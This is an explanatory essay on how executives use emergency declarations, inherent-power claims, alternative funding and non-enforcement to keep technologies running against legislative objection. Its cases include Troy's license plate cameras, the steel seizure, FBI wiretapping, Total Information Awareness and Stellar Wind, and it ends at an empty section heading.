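# How Executives Use Emergency Powers to Keep Technologies Running Over Legislative Objection

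## How an executive can keep a technology that a legislature opposes

Troy, New York's contract with Flock Safety renewed automatically at the end of March 2026, keeping about two dozen automated license plate readers in place. These cameras photograph passing vehicles and store their plate numbers in a searchable database. The city council disputed the renewal and moved to stop the city auditor from paying the bill, about $78,000 a year. Mayor Carmella Mantello then declared a public safety emergency to keep the cameras, as Shrestha (2026) reported in *Troy mayor declares public safety emergency amid Flock camera debate*.

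For decades, executives have kept technologies that legislatures opposed, in disputes over wiretaps, export licenses, phone tracking and, lately, AI models. An executive is the president, cabinet, governor or mayor who runs a government. A legislature is the elected body that passes its laws and approves its spending, such as Congress, a parliament or a city council. Legality is hard to judge when the legislature has refused in some way and the technology keeps running. It then depends on how the legislature refused, which legal device the executive used, and what happens if nobody acts further.

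### Which objections bind an executive

A legislature can object to a technology by voting against it, cutting its budget, turning down a request in committee or letting a legal power lapse. In the United States, the force of an objection depends mostly on whether it became law, which takes a majority in both chambers of Congress and the president's signature, or two thirds of each chamber to override a veto.

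| Form of objection | What it takes | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| A law that bans or limits the technology | Both chambers and a signature, or a veto override | Binding |
| A refusal to provide money | Inaction, or a cut in a spending law | Binding on that money; other money may still pay |
| A sunset (an expiry date on a legal power) that passes without renewal | Inaction | The power ends; the executive needs another basis |
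| A refusal to grant a power the executive wants | Voting a proposal down | Not a ban, but courts give it weight |
| A joint resolution of disapproval (a measure to cancel an executive action) that the president vetoes | Majorities in both chambers | None without an override |
| A concurrent resolution, which never goes to the president | Majorities in both chambers | None, on current doctrine |
| A vote of one chamber, or a committee's refusal | A majority of that chamber or committee | None |

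Concurrent resolutions have less force than they appear to. On June 23, 2026, the Senate voted 50–48 for a House-passed concurrent resolution directing President Trump to end hostilities against Iran. It was the first time both chambers had approved such a direction under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, according to DeCamp's *In Historic First, Congress Passes Concurrent War Powers Resolution* (2026). The White House said the measure had "no significance", according to ABC News' *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump* (2026). The text of the 1973 statute supports the resolution's backers, but the Supreme Court's reasoning in a later deportation case, described below, goes against them.

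A committee's refusal has no more legal force than that, but executives often respect it because the members who refused will also help write next year's budget.

### Four routes around the objection

The most visible route is an emergency declaration, a formal statement by the executive that a crisis exists. It gives the executive extra powers under laws that an earlier legislature passed for use in a crisis, so the executive can invoke them even if the current legislature objects. A mayor's emergency powers usually come from a city charter or local law, whose emergency provisions may be very brief. Troy's procedure was one paragraph long when Mantello used it, according to WAMC's *Troy City Council limits mayor's emergency powers after Flock dispute* (2026).

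An executive can also claim that the power belongs to the office itself and needs no statute. American presidents have based such claims of inherent power on the constitutional clauses that give them "the executive Power" and make them commander in chief. Secrecy helps, because nobody can sue over a program or vote to defund it without knowing that it exists. Justice Robert Jackson, who had been Franklin Roosevelt's attorney general, observed in his opinion in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer* (1952) that prudence had generally kept presidents from relying on such claims to the point of provoking a test in court.

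An executive who lacks funding for a technology can look for spending that needs no vote. Legislatures usually allow some spending of this kind, such as transfers between accounts, outside grants, and contracts small enough to need no approval. Suppose a council must approve any contract above $50,000. A mayor who wants a $78,000 camera system can sign two contracts for $39,000 each. Many procurement codes forbid splitting a purchase like this, but the ban is effective only if someone notices the split and chooses to act on it.

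An executive can respond to an outright ban with non-enforcement, leaving the law on the books but declining to apply it. The US Constitution obliges the president to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed", so on its face this is the weakest of the four positions. In practice it can be the hardest to challenge. Someone who sues in federal court has to show a concrete injury, and non-enforcement benefits the company that the ban would have shut down. Every government also leaves some laws partly unenforced because it lacks staff, and judges are reluctant to decide when non-enforcement stops being a matter of limited resources and becomes defiance of the law.

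### The default rule

A default rule determines whether a program ends or continues if nobody acts. Programs with a sunset clause or an annual budget end by default, while those under a self-renewing contract continue. WAMC (2026) reported that the Troy council tabled its decision on March 19, the contract renewed on April 1, and each side blames the other for the gap.

The default, meaning what happens if the legislature does nothing, matters because blocking a bill is easier than passing one. A committee chair can sit on a bill, party leaders can keep it off the floor, and in the Senate most bills need 60 votes to end debate. All of these obstacles protect the default. If two cities have identical cameras and councils with identical opinions, but one city's contract expires in June while the other's renews, the first city may well lose its cameras while the second keeps them. A renewal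 clause can therefore be enough to entrench a technology, which means making it harder to remove than it was to introduce.

### Youngstown: what a court asks

The leading American case on an executive acting without legislative backing arose from a steel dispute. In late 1951 the steel companies and the United Steelworkers failed to agree on a new contract, and the union later called a nationwide strike for 12:01 a.m. on April 9, 1952. The United States was fighting in Korea and needed steel for nearly all its weapons. A few hours before the strike was due to start, President Harry Truman ordered the secretary of commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's mills and keep them running. Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning and wrote again twelve days later. Congress took no action, and the companies sued.

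Two statutes allowed the president to take property under certain conditions. One was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president direct private production for national defense. The government admitted that it had not met the conditions, and called the act's seizure procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. Congress had also rejected an amendment that would have authorized such emergency seizures in 1947, while writing the Taft-Hartley Act on labor disputes. The government's lawyers relied instead on "inherent power" and pointed out that earlier presidents had seized plants too.

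The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three. In a short and rather absolute opinion for the Court, Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power to issue the order had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. No act of Congress authorized the order, and the Constitution gives lawmaking power to Congress alone "in both good and bad times". Black added that even if earlier presidents had seized businesses without authority, Congress had not lost its lawmaking power.

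Later courts have leaned more on Jackson's concurring opinion, which treats presidential power as something that rises and falls with what Congress has done. Jackson sorted the situations into three:

1. The president acts with the express or implied authorization of Congress. Presidential authority is then at its maximum, because it combines the president's own powers with everything Congress can delegate.
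2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority. This is a "zone of twilight", where the president has only independent powers to rely on, but where congressional inertia may "enable, if not invite" presidential action.
3. The president acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress. Power is then "at its lowest ebb", and the president wins only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control.

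A judge who follows Justice Jackson's opinion in the steel seizure case looks first for a statute that grants the president the power, then for signs that Congress refused it, and only then asks whether the power belongs to the president alone. Jackson put Truman's seizure in his third category, where the president acts against the will of Congress, because Congress had already set three procedures for taking property and Truman had used none of them.

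Under this scheme, an executive with a choice will normally prefer a declared emergency to a bare claim of inherent power. A declaration that fits an emergency statute falls in the first category even if most of the current Congress objects, because an earlier Congress gave the authorization. If Congress lets a surveillance power expire, the executive's lawyers will tend to describe the result as silence, which belongs in the twilight zone, while opponents will describe it as a refusal. Black's use of the 1947 vote helps the opponents if Congress voted something down, but much less if a bill merely ran out of time.

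Jackson was also skeptical of emergency powers themselves. He suspected the framers had guessed that such powers "would tend to kindle emergencies". He cited Weimar Germany, whose constitution let the president suspend individual rights in a crisis. Its governments did so more than 250 times in 13 years, and then Hitler obtained a suspension that was never lifted. Britain had also given its ministers sweeping powers in both world wars, but Parliament could dismiss the ministers. Jackson concluded that emergency powers are compatible with free government only if they are controlled by someone other than the executive who uses them.

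### The National Emergencies Act and Chadha

Congress tried to build that kind of control in the 1970s. The national emergency that Truman proclaimed in December 1950 and cited at the start of his seizure order was still in force two decades later, when a Senate committee set out to study it. The committee found three other emergencies that nobody had ended. Congress then passed the *National Emergencies Act* (1976), which ended the powers that came from the old emergencies and set rules for new ones.

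Under the National Emergencies Act, the president may declare an emergency but must publish the declaration, send it to Congress, and name the specific statutory powers he intends to use. The emergency ends on its anniversary unless the president publishes a notice in the preceding 90 days that it will continue. The president can therefore extend an emergency by publishing this notice, without any action by Congress. Many emergencies have lasted beyond the term of the president who declared them.

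The National Emergencies Act originally gave Congress a stronger check than it has now. Under the 1976 act, Congress could end any emergency by concurrent resolution, with simple majorities in both chambers and without the president's approval. That power did not survive *INS v. Chadha* (1983), an immigration case. Jagdish Chadha had overstayed a student visa, and an immigration judge suspended his deportation in 1974. The law at the time let either chamber of Congress overrule such a decision by itself. The House did so in December 1975, without debate or a recorded vote, on a resolution that members had not seen in print.

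The Supreme Court held that the House's action was legislative in purpose and effect, and that Congress can legislate only by passing a measure in both chambers and giving the president the chance to veto it. The Court also held that the rest of the immigration provision could stand without the one-chamber veto, so the executive kept the power Congress had delegated, free of the condition Congress had attached to it.

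Though *Chadha* concerned a veto by a single chamber, its reasoning also covers concurrent resolutions, which also bypass the president. So in 1985 Congress amended the National Emergencies Act to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Senator Charles Mathias, who had co-chaired the Senate committee behind the original act, argued that little would change in practice, because if majorities wanted an emergency over and the president did not, the two sides would reach the same impasse under either procedure. He understated the change, since a president can now lawfully keep an emergency in force by vetoing the resolution, whereas ignoring a concurrent resolution would have broken the 1976 law. But the Court had caused this loss of congressional power, and the amendment mostly recognized it.

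Congress is still supposed to get a quick vote on ending an emergency. A committee has 15 days to report a resolution, and the chamber then has three days to vote. But either chamber can change its own rules, and the House has repeatedly turned this procedure off. It did so in 2019 for the emergency on the southern border and in 2021 for the one over COVID-19, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025). More recently, Speaker Mike Johnson's majority adopted a rule that blocked debate on ending the emergency behind President Trump's tariffs on Canada, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The block held until February 2026.

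The act also requires each chamber to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending each emergency. A Senate committee held two such reviews of the Iran emergency around 1980. The Congressional Research Service found no public record of another in the next 25 years. By February 2025, members had introduced 16 resolutions to end an emergency. One became law, in 2023, when President Biden signed the measure ending the COVID-19 emergency.

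### Thirty-four senators

If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 of 435 representatives and 67 of 100 senators, so 146 representatives or 34 senators can keep an emergency in force even if everyone else in Congress wants to end it. Under the 1976 procedure, 218 representatives and 51 senators could have ended it.

Overriding a veto takes two thirds of the members who vote, so absences slightly reduce the number of votes needed, but so far not by enough to matter. Congress voted twice in 2019 to end the border emergency, and President Trump vetoed both resolutions. The House voted 248–181 to override the first veto, short of the 286 votes needed. The Senate voted 53–36 to override the second, short of the 60 needed. In February 2026 the House voted 219–211 to end the Canada tariff emergency. The Washington Times (2026) called a veto certain, and on that turnout an override would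 have taken 287 votes.

A mayor's veto offers much weaker protection because city councils are small and a single party often holds nearly every seat. In October 2026, Troy's all-Democratic council overrode its Republican mayor's veto and put restrictions on license plate cameras into law (WAMC, *Troy council overrides mayor's license plate camera law veto*, 2026).

In Congress, the two-thirds vote needed to override a veto helps a program's supporters more if the program continues by default. Suppose 40 percent of each chamber, or 174 representatives and 40 senators, supports a surveillance program. If the program rests on a statute with a sunset, its supporters cannot pass a renewal and it ends. If it rests on an emergency that the president renews each year, the other 261 representatives and 60 senators can pass a resolution against it, but they are too few to override a veto, so the program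 continues.

Congress has more leverage over a program that needs new money each year, because the president cannot veto a refusal to appropriate. A majority of one chamber can block the program's funding, provided the executive has no other account to draw on. Mathias named the appropriations power as one of the remedies still open to Congress after 1985.

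## Wiretapping by presidential order, 1940 to 1978

From 1940 the FBI tapped telephones under a short memorandum by President Franklin Roosevelt. No statute permitted the taps, and one seemed to forbid them. The memorandum had no expiry date, so the taps continued by default. Congress considered wiretapping bills in 1940, 1941 and 1954 but enacted none, and it did not limit wiretaps for national security until 1978.

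### Section 605 and the Nardone rulings

In *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), the Supreme Court decided that agents who tapped a line without trespassing did not violate the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches. In Section 605 of the Communications Act of 1934, Congress made it a crime for "any person" to intercept and divulge a wire or radio message. The Justice Department argued that the law did not apply to federal agents. The Court disagreed on December 20, 1937, in *Nardone v. United States*, and held that prosecutors could not use what agents had overheard. On December 11, 1939, in a second ruling in the same case, it also barred evidence that agents had found by following leads from a tap.

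The department kept wiretapping. According to the Church Committee's *Final Report* (1976), the product of a Senate investigation of the intelligence agencies, the department's lawyers relied heavily on the word "and" in Section 605, which punished people who intercepted a message and divulged it. They reasoned that an agent who listened in and told only a superior had divulged nothing, as long as the information stayed inside the federal government. On this reading, the Nardone rulings limited the government's use of wiretap evidence in court but did not prohibit the wiretaps.

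Robert Jackson, who later wrote the steel seizure opinion, became attorney general in early 1940 and took a stricter view. On March 15 he banned all FBI wiretapping and restored a rule in the bureau's manual that called the practice unethical. The ban lasted a little over two months.

### Roosevelt's memorandum of May 21, 1940

Roosevelt overruled Jackson in a memorandum. He agreed with the Court that in normal times government wiretapping "is almost bound to lead to abuse of civil rights", but he was convinced that the justices had never meant their ruling to cover "grave matters involving the defense of the nation". He wrote that other countries had sent agents abroad to prepare sabotage, and that it would be too late to act after the sabotage had happened.

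The memorandum did set limits. The attorney general had to investigate the need for each tap before approving it, and the targets had to be people suspected of subversion against the US government, including suspected spies. Roosevelt also asked Jackson to keep the taps to a minimum and to limit them "insofar as possible to aliens".

Nobody outside the executive had any part in enforcing these limits. The memorandum did not require a warrant, a report to Congress or an end date for any tap, and it never mentioned section 605. Roosevelt argued about what the justices had intended, but they had been interpreting a statute that had no exception for national defense, so the memorandum is weak as legal reasoning. Jackson later said this was the only case he could recall in which Roosevelt "declined to abide by a decision of the Supreme Court" (quoted in Katyal and Caplan, 2008, *The Surprisingly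 Stronger Case for the Legality of the NSA Surveillance Program*).

### The bills of 1940 and 1941

Roosevelt and Jackson wanted a statute as well. On June 12, 1940, three weeks after the memorandum, a House subcommittee held a hearing on H.J. Res. 553, which would have let the FBI tap wires in national defense investigations (House Judiciary Committee, *Wire tapping for national defense*, 1940). Two days later, Representative Emanuel Celler reported an amended version, H.J. Res. 571 (Celler, *Permitting wire tapping in certain cases*, 1940). On June 19 the Rules Committee proposed terms for a floor debate (Sabath, *Consideration of House joint resolution 571*, 1940). The measure never became law.

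The House tried again in 1941, holding hearings on two new bills from February 3 to 26, according to the Monthly Catalog's *To authorize wire tapping* (1941). On February 21 Roosevelt wrote to Representative Thomas Eliot that he had "no compunction" about tapping spies and saboteurs, but he thought the original proposal went too far because it would have let any cabinet officer approve taps in felony cases.

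A narrower bill, H.R. 4228, reached the House on April 1. It would have let the FBI tap wires with the attorney general's specific approval, made the recordings admissible in court and given similar powers to Army and Navy intelligence (Camp 1941, *Authorizing wire tapping in certain cases*). The House defeated it in mid-1941 by 154 votes to 146, as Representative Granger told his Utah constituents in *Wire Tapping Legislation Defeated by House*.

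Wiretapping continued after the defeat. Jackson had already told the chairman of the Judiciary Committee, in a letter of March 19, that section 605 punished only interception followed by disclosure. "Any person, with no risk of penalty, may tap telephone wires", he wrote, a year after he had forbidden the FBI to do it. The Church Committee thought the Judiciary Committee's members must have understood that the FBI would tap with or without a new law, and needed one only to use the results in court.

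Members who voted no because they disliked wiretapping therefore got a poor result. The surveillance continued, and prosecutors still could not use it as evidence at trial, so judges rarely ruled on it.

Later in 1941, after the labor leader Harry Bridges discovered that he was under surveillance, Jackson's successor, Francis Biddle, acknowledged the policy at a press conference. Biddle said agents could tap wires in espionage, sabotage and kidnapping cases, although Roosevelt's memorandum did not mention kidnapping. He told J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, that he would keep to the department's reading of section 605 until the courts decided otherwise.

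### The 1946 renewal

On July 17, 1946, Attorney General Tom Clark asked President Harry Truman to renew the authority. Clark's letter quoted Roosevelt's memorandum but left out its last sentence, which limited taps to a minimum and, where possible, to aliens. Clark also asked for new authority to tap in "cases vitally affecting the domestic security, or where human life is in jeopardy". Truman approved. According to Katyal and Caplan, Hoover had drafted the letter.

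Truman probably did not know he was widening the power. In February 1950 an aide, George Elsey, compared the two documents and warned him that Clark's language was "a very far cry from the 1940 directive". The White House drafted an order that would have restored something close to Roosevelt's terms. Truman never issued it, and the Church Committee could not establish why.

Congress came closest to imposing a warrant requirement in 1954. Attorney General Herbert Brownell wanted a law that would admit evidence from national security wiretaps that no judge had approved. He argued that a court application might leak, since a clerk, stenographer and bailiff could learn of it. The House Judiciary Committee agreed with him, but the full House amended the bill to require a warrant. The Justice Department then withheld its support, and the Senate never formally considered the bill.

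The House had voted for judicial control, but the taps continued without it. When Hoover asked in 1955 whether President Dwight Eisenhower should approve the practice, Brownell replied that Roosevelt's approval was enough. Brownell had gone further on hidden microphones in May 1954, when he let the FBI plant them without asking the attorney general each time, even where agents had to trespass. Jackson's 1940 ban formally remained in effect until Attorney General Robert Kennedy rescinded it in March 1962.

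### How many taps, and on whom

In November 1975, Attorney General Edward Levi gave the Senate yearly counts of FBI wiretaps and microphones. His draft testimony is in *Levi Testimony* (1975), a file that White House aide Mike Duval circulated.

| Year | Telephone wiretaps | Microphones |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 6 | 6 |
| 1945 | 519 | 186 |
| 1949 | 471 | 75 |
| 1954 | 322 | 99 |
| 1960 | 115 | 74 |
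| 1964 | 260 | 106 |
| 1967 | 113 | 0 |
| 1974 | 190 | 42 |

The counts include a tap twice if it ran across two calendar years. They cover both criminal and intelligence cases before 1968 but only intelligence cases afterward, so the later numbers understate total federal wiretapping.

The number of wiretaps fell after the war but was back to 90 percent of its 1945 peak by 1949. It dropped steeply in the mid-1960s, when a Senate subcommittee began to investigate federal eavesdropping. Hoover had kept a ceiling of about 80 on the number of taps and microphones running at once. One of his assistant directors later testified that Hoover told his staff to halve that ceiling because he was concerned that the subcommittee might look into the FBI. Although no bill had passed, the prospect of hostile questions seems to have reduced the surveillance more than the votes of 1941 and 1954 did.

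Defenders of the program point out that German armies were overrunning France when Roosevelt signed the memorandum in 1940, and that foreign agents were at work in the United States. Even the Church Committee, which was critical of the program, credited electronic surveillance with providing "vital intelligence" about foreign powers and important leads in counterespionage cases.

That is a good argument for tapping foreign agents, but a much weaker one for many of the taps the FBI placed. In November 1941 Biddle approved a tap on an organization although he had noted that it had "no record of espionage at this time". In 1945 agents tapped an official and sent two of Truman's aides reports on the calls, including transcripts of conversations with Supreme Court Justice Felix Frankfurter and the newspaper columnist Drew Pearson. Robert Kennedy authorized wiretaps on Martin Luther King Jr., as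 Today in Civil Liberties History recounts.

The sugar lobby case of the early 1960s is the hardest to justify as national defense. In early 1961, while investigating lobbying over sugar legislation, the FBI bugged a hotel room that a congressman was using. In June 1962 its staff proposed seven more wiretaps. To stay under Hoover's limit on taps, they planned to suspend intelligence taps on other targets while the new ones ran.

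The defense also claims that presidents acted on legal advice from their attorneys general, but in 1940 the president overruled his attorney general, who had banned wiretapping. Charles Fahy, a Justice Department lawyer, later wrote an opinion supporting the president. In 1946 the attorney general's letter gave an incomplete account of the authorization Truman was renewing. The rule that an attorney general must approve each wiretap was a safeguard when officials followed it, but the Church Committee found that they often ignored it. The rule never applied to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. From the early 1960s until 1973 the NSA kept a watch list that included more than a thousand American citizens and domestic groups, and for many years no attorney general knew about it.

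Defenders of the program also argue that Congress knew of it and let it happen. In the steel seizure case, Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that a long, unbroken executive practice can help define presidential power if Congress knows of it and never questions it. Katyal and Caplan think Roosevelt's program fails this test because Congress never openly accepted it, and they conclude that it was illegal, though they call the point debatable. The defenders have a stronger case on Congress's knowledge than that suggests, since Biddle announced the policy to the press and Brownell said that he had explained it to both judiciary committees in 1954. But it is difficult to call the practice unquestioned, because the House voted that same year to put it under the control of judges.

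### The 1968 law and the Keith decision

In 1967 the Supreme Court abandoned *Olmstead* and held that the Fourth Amendment protects telephone conversations, but it left national security cases open. Congress responded with Title III of the Omnibus Crime Control and Safe Streets Act of 1968, which set up a warrant procedure for wiretaps and microphones in criminal investigations. The act also left the national security question open, providing in section 2511(3) that nothing in it or in section 605 would limit the president's constitutional power to protect the country against foreign attack, the overthrow of the government or any other "clear and present danger" to it.

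Senator Philip Hart explained during the debate that this language gave the president no new power and did not affect any power he might already have. Attorney General Ramsey Clark supported an amendment to remove the references to domestic threats, because the Justice Department considered them vague and easy to abuse. The Senate rejected the amendment.

Congress wrote section 2511(3) to avoid taking a position, but the department later used it, in effect, as its standard for approving warrantless taps. Officials drew a checklist of five purposes from its wording, including preventing the overthrow of the government, and approved a tap if it served any one of them.

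The courts got the chance to rule on warrantless wiretapping because *Alderman v. United States* (1969) required the government to produce its surveillance records in criminal cases. Warrantless taps then surfaced in trials even when prosecutors did not want to use them. On June 19, 1972, the Supreme Court decided *United States v. United States District Court*, known as the Keith case after the trial judge, Damon Keith. It held that the Fourth Amendment requires a judge's prior approval for surveillance of domestic organizations with no connection to a foreign power. The Court also rejected the government's reliance on Section 2511(3), finding that the section conferred no power.

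The Keith decision ended the legal basis for the "domestic security" taps that Truman had approved 26 years earlier, but it did not reduce the number of warrantless taps. The FBI ran 108 in 1972, 123 in 1973 and 190 in 1974, now under a policy that required a "significant connection with a foreign power, its agents or agencies". The Court had not ruled on taps with such a connection, and it had suggested that Congress might write separate standards for domestic security cases.

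### The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act

Congress instead wrote standards for the foreign cases. A bill introduced in March 1976 with Levi's support would have required a warrant from one of seven designated judges to tap an agent of a foreign power. It left other surveillance, such as the tapping of Americans abroad, to whatever constitutional power the president might have. The Senate held hearings on a successor bill in 1977 and 1978. The Senate Intelligence Committee's volume of testimony, *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978*, reprints the Church Committee's findings on intrusive techniques and political abuse.

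Some lawyers think the act's supporters read too much into Keith. *FISA Section 702*, a law review article that calls a later part of the act unconstitutional, notes that Justice Lewis Powell's opinion stressed nearly fifty times that the case concerned domestic threats. That is a fair reading of Keith, but Congress did not need the Court's permission to legislate. By 1978 the Supreme Court had not decided the harder issue of whether the Constitution gives the president a power over foreign intelligence that no statute can remove. Two federal appeals courts had upheld warrantless taps on foreign agents, but no statute forbade those taps at the time.

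The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) became law on October 25, 1978. It repealed section 2511(3), and its exclusivity clause made FISA and the criminal wiretap law "the exclusive means" of conducting electronic surveillance as the act defines it. Congress thus told presidents plainly that they could not rely on inherent power for such surveillance. A president who bypassed FISA would be acting in the category where presidential power is weakest, of the three Jackson described in the steel seizure case.

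FISA also made it a crime to conduct electronic surveillance under color of law "except as authorized by statute". After 2001, government lawyers argued that a resolution authorizing military force was such a statute, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Authority to Conduct Warrantless Electronic Surveillance to Gather Foreign Intelligence Information*.

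## Surveillance programs Congress defunded, never approved or let expire, 2001 to 2026

Within four weeks of the September 11, 2001, attacks, President George W. Bush secretly authorized a wiretapping program that bypassed FISA and the special court that approves its warrants. Meanwhile, the Pentagon was openly designing a broader system to search everyday records for signs of terrorism. Congress cut off funding for the Pentagon system in 2003, while the wiretapping program continued on presidential orders until 2007.

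### Total Information Awareness

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, opened an Information Awareness Office in January 2002. John Poindexter, a retired admiral who had been Ronald Reagan's national security adviser, led the office. A jury had convicted him in 1990 of lying to Congress in the Iran-Contra affair, though an appeals court threw out the verdict. The office's main project was Total Information Awareness (TIA).

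The theory behind TIA was that terrorists preparing an attack have to do ordinary things that leave records, such as renting cars, buying chemicals and applying for visas. A team playing the attackers would invent plots and work out what records each one would leave. Software would then search many government and commercial databases for similar patterns of records and link the people it found. DARPA also paid for research on a filter that would hide names until an analyst got permission to see them. DARPA told Congress in May 2003 that its tests used only invented records and data the government could already obtain lawfully.

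Computer scientists doubted that the idea would work. The US policy committee of the Association for Computing Machinery, their professional society, warned the Senate in January 2003 that even a small error rate would turn many innocent people into suspects. Software that wrongly flagged one person in a thousand, for example, would flag about 290,000 people in a country of 290 million.

Congress first restricted TIA in a February 2003 spending law. An amendment by Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, required a detailed report on the program and barred its use on Americans without further legislation. DARPA delivered the report in May and renamed the project Terrorism Information Awareness. In July, senators publicized another of the office's projects, a market where traders could bet on events such as assassinations. The Pentagon canceled the market within a day or so, and Poindexter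 resigned in August.

The defense spending law that Bush signed on September 30, 2003 barred any spending on TIA. House and Senate negotiators ordered DARPA to close Poindexter's office immediately but let the agency keep a few projects, including translation software and a system for spotting disease outbreaks.

The clause that cut off the money made an exception for "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools for counterterrorism foreign intelligence", described in a classified annex and funded through the intelligence budget. Congress limited these tools to military operations abroad and to foreign intelligence work that was either wholly overseas or wholly aimed at non-US citizens.

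The Associated Press reported in February 2004 that some of Poindexter's projects had moved to intelligence agencies. Steven Aftergood, who studies government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, told the AP that the congressional action looked like "a shell game". Shane Harris's *National Journal* article *TIA Lives On* (2006) traced two major components to a research office at NSA headquarters. TIA's prototype system had become "Basketball", and a set of tools to help analysts work together had become "Topsail". When Wyden asked about such transfers at a Senate hearing in February 2006, General Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, said he would answer in closed session.

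Some legislators knowingly approved the transfer when they negotiated the exception, and both chambers passed the bill containing it by huge margins. TIA is therefore a poor example of a president defying Congress, because the executive used other money that Congress had supplied. But Congress's consent was weak. Most members voted for a public ban, few are likely to have read the annex, and voters had no way to learn what the annex paid for.

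### Stellar Wind

Bush signed the first authorization for the program known inside the government as Stellar Wind on October 4, 2001. It let the NSA intercept the contents of calls and emails into or out of the United States without a warrant if the agency had reason to think one party was connected to terrorism. The NSA also collected bulk records of whom people called and emailed, a practice officials did not acknowledge for years.

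Congress later ordered the inspectors general of five agencies, including the NSA and the Justice Department, to investigate. Their unclassified *Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009) describes how the renewals worked. Each authorization lasted about 45 days. Before each renewal, intelligence officials wrote an assessment of the terrorist threat, and some of them called these assessments "scary memos". The director of central intelligence signed the assessment, the attorney general certified that the program was legal, and the president signed the renewal. Bush said in December 2005 that he had renewed the program more than 30 times.

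Everyone who could enforce the program's 45-day limit worked for the president, although the limit resembled a sunset clause. The officials who wrote the assessments knew the program's survival depended on what they wrote. Attorney General John Ashcroft certified the first authorization on the day he learned of the program.

The White House relied on one Justice Department lawyer, John Yoo, for its legal analysis, and his superior did not know about the program. The department's inspector general called this arrangement "extraordinary and inappropriate". Yoo argued in November 2001 that FISA could not restrict the president's power to conduct warrantless searches for national security, and that courts should not read it as doing so unless Congress had clearly said so. FISA's exclusivity clause was about as clear as Congress could make it. Yoo's memorandum also omitted the steel seizure case.

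### What Congress had refused

*The New York Times* revealed the wiretapping on December 16, 2005. The Justice Department then publicly defended it with a different argument, that Congress had approved the program without mentioning it. On September 14, 2001, Congress had authorized the president to use "all necessary and appropriate force" against those responsible for the attacks, and the department argued that intercepting an enemy's messages is a normal part of war. On this view, Bush was acting with congressional support, which is when presidential power is strongest.

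Opponents cited powers that Congress had declined to grant. Tom Daschle, the Senate majority leader in 2001, wrote in *The Washington Post* that the White House had asked at the last minute to add the words "in the United States" to the authorization, and he had refused. FISA's wartime provision allowed warrantless surveillance for only 15 days after a declaration of war. Congress had also amended FISA in October 2001, at the administration's request, but kept the requirement for court orders.

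Attorney General Alberto Gonzales told reporters on December 19, 2005 that the administration had discussed changing FISA with some members of Congress, who advised that this would be "difficult, if not impossible". He later explained that the difficulty lay in changing the law without exposing the program. Even so, avoiding a vote it might lose made it harder for the administration to argue that Congress had already approved the program. The Supreme Court weakened that argument further in June 2006, when it held in *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* that the 2001 authorization did not override existing limits on military trials.

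Defenders of the program had a stronger argument that Congress knew about it. The inspectors general counted 17 briefings for members of Congress and their staff before the newspaper story. But the White House chose who attended, and the members could not discuss the program with colleagues or staff who lacked clearance. In July 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller, the top Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, wrote a letter of concern to Vice President Dick Cheney by hand because he could not show it to a typist or a lawyer, and he kept a copy in a safe.

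### The clash of March 2004

The main resistance came from inside the Justice Department. After Yoo left in 2003, two lawyers, Patrick Philbin and Jack Goldsmith, reviewed the program and concluded that part of it had no adequate legal basis. Documents released later showed that their main concern was the bulk collection of internet records, covering who emailed whom and when. When Ashcroft was hospitalized with severe pancreatitis on March 4, 2004, his deputy, James Comey, became acting attorney general and refused to certify the next renewal.

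On the afternoon of March 10, the day before the authorization was due to expire, Cheney and other officials briefed congressional leaders in the White House. Gonzales, then the president's lawyer, later testified that the leaders had agreed the program should continue despite the department's objections. Daschle, Rockefeller and the House Democratic leader, Nancy Pelosi, denied having agreed.

That evening Gonzales and the White House chief of staff, Andrew Card, went to Ashcroft's hospital room to get his signature. Comey got there first. Ashcroft told Gonzales and Card that he shared Comey's concerns and that Comey was now the attorney general.

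Bush renewed the program the next day anyway, and Gonzales signed in the attorney general's place. Comey, FBI director Robert Mueller and several others prepared to resign. Bush met Comey and Mueller on March 12 and told them to make whatever changes the Justice Department needed. Over the next three weeks he stopped the activities that the department's lawyers considered legally unsupported.

Lawyers whom the president could have fired forced this change, and Congress had no part in it. Their leverage was the scandal that a mass resignation would have caused eight months before an election. They objected to only part of the program. Goldsmith wrote a new opinion in May 2004 based on the 2001 authorization of force, and the warrantless interception of calls and emails continued for almost three more years.

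### From presidential orders to statute

The administration then moved the program, one part at a time, under orders from the FISA court and later under laws.

| What the NSA collected | On the president's authority alone | Later legal basis | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk internet records | October 2001 to March 2004 | FISA court order, July 2004 | The NSA dropped it in December 2011 |
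| Bulk phone records | October 2001 to May 2006 | FISA court orders under Section 215 | A 2015 law; collection stopped that November |
| Contents of international calls and emails | October 2001 to January 2007 | FISA court orders, then laws of 2007 and 2008 | Congress let the law expire in June 2026, but collection continues |

The last presidential authorization for the NSA's warrantless wiretapping program expired on February 1, 2007. By then Democrats controlled Congress, and a federal judge in Detroit had ruled the program unconstitutional. An appeals court later threw out the case because the plaintiffs could not prove that the NSA had spied on them. Within months, a FISA court judge narrowed the court orders that had replaced the presidential authorizations. At the administration's request, Congress passed the temporary Protect America Act in August 2007.

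The FISA Amendments Act of July 10, 2008 gave the interception program a longer-term legal basis in a new Section 702. It also protected phone companies from lawsuits over their earlier cooperation. Bush had relied on a secret claim of inherent power until internal dissent, a newspaper story and court pressure ended that approach. Congress then legalized much of what he had done without its approval.

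The inspectors general found limited evidence of Stellar Wind's value. FBI agents told them that most of its leads had no connection to terrorism. CIA officers had difficulty naming cases in which the program had been decisive, partly because they used it alongside other sources. Hayden and other senior officials valued it more highly and thought it had filled a gap in coverage.

### Section 215 and the 2015 lapse

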